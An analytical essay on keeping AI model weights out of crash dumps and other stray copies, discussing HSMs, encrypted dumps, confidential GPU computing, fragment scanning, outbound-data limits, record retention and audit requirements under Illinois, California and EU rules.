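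Outside checking also fails when the outsiders do not look. GAO, the auditor that works for the US Congress, examined eight cloud systems used by federal agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for only three. They did not always review the monitoring material that the provider had sent them. (GAO did not name the systems, so this may or may not involve Microsoft.)

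A reviewer with access could test the main claims fairly quickly. To check the 95% figure, she would need a list of all machines able to sign tokens and, for each one, a statement signed by its processor that confidential computing was on. To check the HSMs, she would ask for the log of every key created, released or retired, and look for any kept longer than the rotation schedule allows. To check the handling of crash dumps, she could ask Microsoft to crash a test machine with a dummy key in memory, then trace where the dump file goes.

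### Why an HSM suits a key and not a model

An HSM works well for signing because very little data has to go in or out. With the RS256 method, the signing service hashes a token's text to 32 bytes and sends the hash to the HSM, which uses the private key to return a 256-byte signature. Because the key stays inside the HSM, an intruder who controls the signing service can get forged signatures only while they have access, and each request can leave an entry in the HSM's log.

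The main difficulty with signing tokens inside an HSM is volume. If one HSM could make 1,000 signatures a second and a provider needed 200,000, the provider would have to run 200 HSMs, and every sign-in would wait for a message to travel to one and back. This may be why a large provider would keep the key in an HSM but release a copy to its signing machines. Microsoft is now building small HSM chips into Azure's servers, which it says removes the delay. It does not say in its progress pages whether these chips are used for token signing.

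Running a model is different because an ordinary language model multiplies its input by all its weights to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). Some designs use only some of the weights each time, which lowers the figures below but doesn't remove the problem. A model with a trillion one-byte weights that produces 20 tokens a second has to read 20 terabytes of weights a second. If eight GPUs share the work, each reads 2.5 terabytes a second, which it can do only because the weights are in its own memory. If the weights were in a separate secure box connected by a 10-gigabit-per-second line, sending them to the GPUs would take about 13 minutes for each token.

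The secure box would therefore have to contain the GPUs, which would make it larger and more complex than an HSM. An HSM accepts a few kinds of request and runs little software, so its makers can examine nearly all of that software. A server for a large model runs drivers, a serving program and monitoring tools. Engineers update these often and need to investigate when the server fails.

HSMs can still protect weights indirectly by holding the key that decrypts the stored files. The HSM releases that key only to approved servers and logs each release. Once a server has the key, the safety of the weights depends on what the server does with them.

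### Keeping weights out of dumps

Switching dumps off is the simplest measure. On Linux, an administrator can set the maximum size of a core dump to zero, and NVIDIA's GPU dumps stay off unless someone turns them on. Without dumps, engineers have little to study when a program fails, which makes it harder to diagnose rare faults that appear only under real traffic. The Linux kernel also doesn't enforce the size limit when it passes a dump directly to a crash-handling program, as many versions of Linux do by default. An administrator who only sets the limit to zero may therefore still be collecting dumps. A reviewer should ask for the result of a deliberate crash as well as the settings. She could also ask for the history of changes to the settings, since an engineer may turn dumps on temporarily and forget to turn them off.

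Engineers lose less diagnostic information if they exclude only particular regions of memory from a crash dump. The serving program marks the buffers that hold the weights so that the operating system leaves them out of any dump, and the GPU settings recommended for vLLM do the same for the GPU's memory. Engineers still get the details of the fault, but they cannot see whether the weights were corrupted, which is occasionally the fault.

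The weakness is that someone has to mark every buffer. Weights pass through several on the way from disk to GPU, and a new version of the loading software may add another. Broadwell and colleagues tried to solve the same problem of forgotten copies for passwords by tracing every variable a secret could reach. Weights are so large that the size of a dump can serve as a cruder check. If dumps from a certain program are normally 3 gigabytes and one is 90, it contains something it should not. A log of dump sizes takes almost no effort to keep and would be among the first things to request. It would not reveal a dump with only a few hundred megabytes of weights, so a developer could also load dummy weights with a recognisable pattern, crash the program after each software update, search the dump for the pattern, and keep the results.

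### Handling a dump that may contain weights

When engineers need a full dump, the crash handler can encrypt it while writing it. The handler generates a random key for that one file, encrypts the file with it, and encrypts the random key with a public key whose private half is in an HSM. An engineer who wants to read the dump uses the HSM to decrypt the random key. The encrypted key is only a few hundred bytes, so an HSM can do this easily even though it could never hold the dump.

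This arrangement gives an investigator a separate log entry for each time someone unlocked a dump, which Microsoft did not have. An intruder who downloads the encrypted file can't read it without also making a request to the HSM, and the developer can require a second person to approve that request. At 2 gigabytes a second, encrypting 125 gigabytes takes about a minute, during which the server is out of service. Approval takes longer, particularly at night. The protection ends once an engineer has decrypted the dump, because the readable copy can then be sent anywhere the engineer's computer allows. It also fails if the handler writes the file to disk before encrypting it, which leaves a readable copy there for a time.

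Debugging crash dumps only inside the protected environment keeps the readable copy from leaving it. Engineers connect to a machine there and see the debugger on their screens, but cannot download the file. Microsoft has now adopted roughly this rule. Engineers tend to dislike it because their usual tools may be missing and they can't simply send a dump to the maker of a faulty driver. It also brings more people and software into the network where activity most needs to be kept low.

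The rule protects weights better than it protects keys. One prime of a signing key is 128 bytes, or 256 characters on the screen, and an engineer (or an intruder using the engineer's account) could photograph it. If a screen shows 5,000 bytes, photographing a terabyte of weights would take 200 million pictures, so the developer mainly has to prevent file transfers. The record to ask for is a list of every file that left the environment, with the reason. The list should be short, and if it has hundreds of entries a month marked "exception", the rule is mostly not being followed.

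### Confidential computing on GPUs

Recent GPUs can extend the protection of a confidential virtual machine to their own work. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The virtual machine and the GPU each produce a signed statement of their identity and the software they are running, a procedure called attestation.
2. A key server compares the statements with a list of approved versions. If they match, it releases the key to the stored weights.
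3. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection.
4. The GPU uses them while its hardware blocks other programs and the machine's operator from reading them.

Some GPUs hold the weights unencrypted in their own memory, behind a hardware barrier. The barrier is meant to stop a cloud provider's staff, or an intruder who has taken over the host machine, from copying the weights or taking a useful snapshot of that memory.

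Such protection hardly slows long calculations on the GPU, but it does slow moving data to and from the GPU, because each transfer has to be encrypted. Engineers may also lose tools that measure or pause the GPU from outside, because these tools work much like an attack. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protection, often through physical access to the machine or faults in its firmware.

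A crash handler inside the protected machine can still read its memory. For dumps, this is the larger weakness, and it applies to Microsoft's signing machines. If the approved software includes a handler that writes full dumps to ordinary storage, the hardware will attest to that software, and a crash will still copy the weights there.

Attestation leaves an unusually good record because the hardware signs each statement with a key that the developer doesn't hold, whereas most logs are a company's own account of what it did. The statement can also show whether debugging access was allowed. A reviewer could compare the stored statements with the key server's log and ask about any release of the weights' key that has no matching statement. She, or someone she trusts, would also have to examine the approved software, because the statement identifies its version but doesn't show that the version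 is safe.

### Searching for stray copies and limiting outbound data

A developer can also look for weights that have already reached the wrong place by picking short runs of bytes from the model and searching files for them. If it takes a 32-byte run from every 100 megabytes of a one-terabyte model, the resulting 10,000 runs take up 320 kilobytes. Any file with an unbroken stretch of slightly more than 100 megabytes of the weights must include at least one of these runs. Accidental matches will practically never happen if the developer avoids repetitive parts of the model, such as long rows of zeros.

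Searching for weight fragments is safer than searching for the exact bytes of the 2016 key, because the scanning machines don't need a copy of the whole secret. A thief who stole the list of fragments would have about a three-millionth of the model.

The search can catch accidental copies and careless theft, but it will miss fragments if the file has been compressed or encrypted, or if the weights are stored at a different precision. The serving program may also rearrange the weights in GPU memory, so the developer should take fragments from that arrangement as well as from the stored file. Reading a 125-gigabyte dump at 1 gigabyte a second takes about two minutes, a small delay if the scan happens before an engineer can open the file. A list of scans with no matches is weak evidence by itself. A reviewer can trust it more if the developer has also planted test files and can show that the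 scanner found them.

The last measure is to limit how much data can leave the protected environment. A firewall or gateway counts the outgoing bytes and blocks or slows traffic above a set amount. This helps protect weights because they are large and so take longer to send under a limit. But the limit has to apply to all servers combined. If each of 1,000 servers may send out 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who controls all of them can send out a terabyte in a day without exceeding any server's limit.

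For weights, the counter belongs at the boundary of the servers that run the model. In Microsoft's hypothesis, the key first moved between two of the company's own networks, and a counter at the edge of the company would have missed that step. Engineers who have good reasons to move a checkpoint or a large dump will hit the limit and ask for exemptions. A standing exemption for the debugging team would let weights leave in a dump, which the limit is meant to prevent.

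Byte counts take little storage. At 100 bytes per server per minute, 1,000 servers produce about 53 gigabytes of records in a year. Even if every detailed log were gone, an investigator might be able to tell from these counts that 125 gigabytes went to the debugging environment on a certain night.

### What AI developers have disclosed

Public statements by AI developers cover access to weights and outbound traffic better than they cover debugging. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, its announcement described more than 100 security controls but did not mention memory dumps. The controls included a rule that two people must authorise access to weights, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Anthropic said such limits turn the large size of the weights into an advantage for the defender.

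In their published documents, AI developers treat confidential computing more as a goal than as a finished system. In 2024 OpenAI argued for GPUs whose identity can be verified, so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular chips. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published research on running models inside attested machines. Neither publication gives the share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers that work this way. Microsoft has given that kind of figure for its signing machines.

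Microsoft also develops AI, but its 2026 reports mention AI mostly as a tool for attackers and defenders. Microsoft presents the new HSM chips as protecting keys for "cloud and AI workloads", which would help protect the credentials that unlock weights. In the accompanying article, Microsoft reports that it has cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources and brought the separation of credentials between environments to 98.7%. Both changes would make it harder to get from an engineer's account to a server with weights on it, but neither summary mentions memory dumps.

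This silence is weak evidence about what developers do. A company may turn off dumps on every server without announcing it, and there are decent reasons not to publish details of a debugging system. But customers and governments cannot tell such a company from one that has never considered turning them off. A developer could tell them, without helping attackers much, whether dumps are off on servers that hold weights, whether dumps may leave the protected environment, and how long it keeps the records.

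### How long to keep the records

The Cyber Safety Review Board's rule is to keep a signing key's logs for the key's active life and at least two years more. This works because a stolen key can't be used for new forgeries once services stop accepting it, and the extra years leave time to discover old ones.

Weights have no such end, because a developer can stop offering a model but can't make a stolen copy stop working. The developer may also keep its own copy. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has publicly released, so a thief could still take an old model years after customers stopped using it. "Active use plus two years" would be a poor rule for such a company, because the logs would disappear while the weights could still be stolen.

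Late discovery is also more likely, because someone can run stolen weights on private machines without contacting the developer. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026, withdraws it in 2028 and deletes its last copy in 2030. In 2033, a copy turns up on a stranger's server. The table shows which records would remain under different rules.

| Logs kept until | Date of deletion | Available in 2033? |
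|---|---|---|
| Two years after the model is withdrawn | 2030 | No |
| Two years after the developer's last copy is deleted | 2032 | No |
| Ten years after the developer's last copy is deleted | 2040 | Yes |

The investigation would still matter in 2033 if the same weakness had exposed later models, or if the 2026 model could help someone do serious harm. The old model will probably have little commercial value by then, but it won't necessarily be less useful for causing harm just because better models exist.

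As with signing keys, a developer could delete the bulky network and system logs after about two years. It should permanently keep a short register of files that contain or might contain weights. For each checkpoint or dump, the register would list its name, size and hash, the result of the search for fragments, who opened it, where it went and when it was deleted. At a kilobyte per entry, a company that writes 1,000 dumps a day would add 365 megabytes to the register each year.

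Crash dumps should be deleted quickly, because an attacker could steal them and few engineers will need them after a few weeks. But deleting a dump also destroys the only direct evidence of what it contained, which is partly why nobody can now determine whether the 2016 key was ever in one. If a developer records the dump's size and search result in the register, it can delete the dump and still answer such a question later, at least as well as the search allowed.

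### Audits required by law

So far these records are mostly voluntary, and few outsiders have a right to see them. Illinois will change this to some extent. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the state's law of July 2026 is the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The scope of the audit will determine whether the auditor examines memory dumps. If the auditor mainly compares a developer's conduct with its published safety framework, a promise to "secure model weights" would largely leave it to the auditor whether to check dumps. The auditor could test a more specific promise, such as keeping dumps that contain weights inside the protected environment.

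California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it does not require an outside audit. Its incident-reporting rule requires them to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer that found weights in a misplaced crash dump, or even lost such a dump, might therefore not have to report it under that rule.

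The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the records described here. It is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its suggestions for protecting unreleased weights include keeping an internal register of every device and location that stores them, decrypting them only into temporary memory, and using confidential computing where appropriate. The code does not mention dumps by name, but a dump containing weights is a stored copy, so it belongs in the register. Writing the dump to disk also defeats the purpose of decrypting only into temporary memory. An auditor with the register could search a developer's debugging folders for fragments of the weights and check whether the register lists every file that contains them.
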